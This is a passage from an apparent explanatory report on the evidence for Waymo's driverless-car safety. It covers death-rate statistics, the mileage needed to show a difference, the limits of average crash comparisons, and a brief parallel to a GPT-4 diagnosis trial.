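The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data*, a news article about Waymo in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one of its cars in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. Even one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for city driving. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. For deaths and serious injuries together, the article's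 figures work out to three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

None of this shows how the cars handle rare situations. Both studies compare average crash rates, and a car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail in situations that most people handle easily. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into construction closures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety statistics can understate unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

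Few other tasks have such a detailed record of human errors. In the trial of difficult diagnoses, GPT-4 working alone scored well above the doctors, so a system that falls well short of perfect can still do better than people. But the trial measured diagnosis scores rather than harm to patients, and it did not follow the model through months of ordinary use. Even for driverless cars, the record covers only Waymo well. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.
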